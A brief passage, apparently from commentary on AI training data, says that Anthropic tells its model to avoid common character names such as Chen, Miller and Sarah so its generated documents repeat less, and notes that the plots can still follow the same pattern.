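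Anthropic has already had to deal with repetition in its own training documents. It instructs the model never to use certain common names, including Chen, Miller and Sarah. The list can vary the characters' names, but their stories can still follow the same plot.
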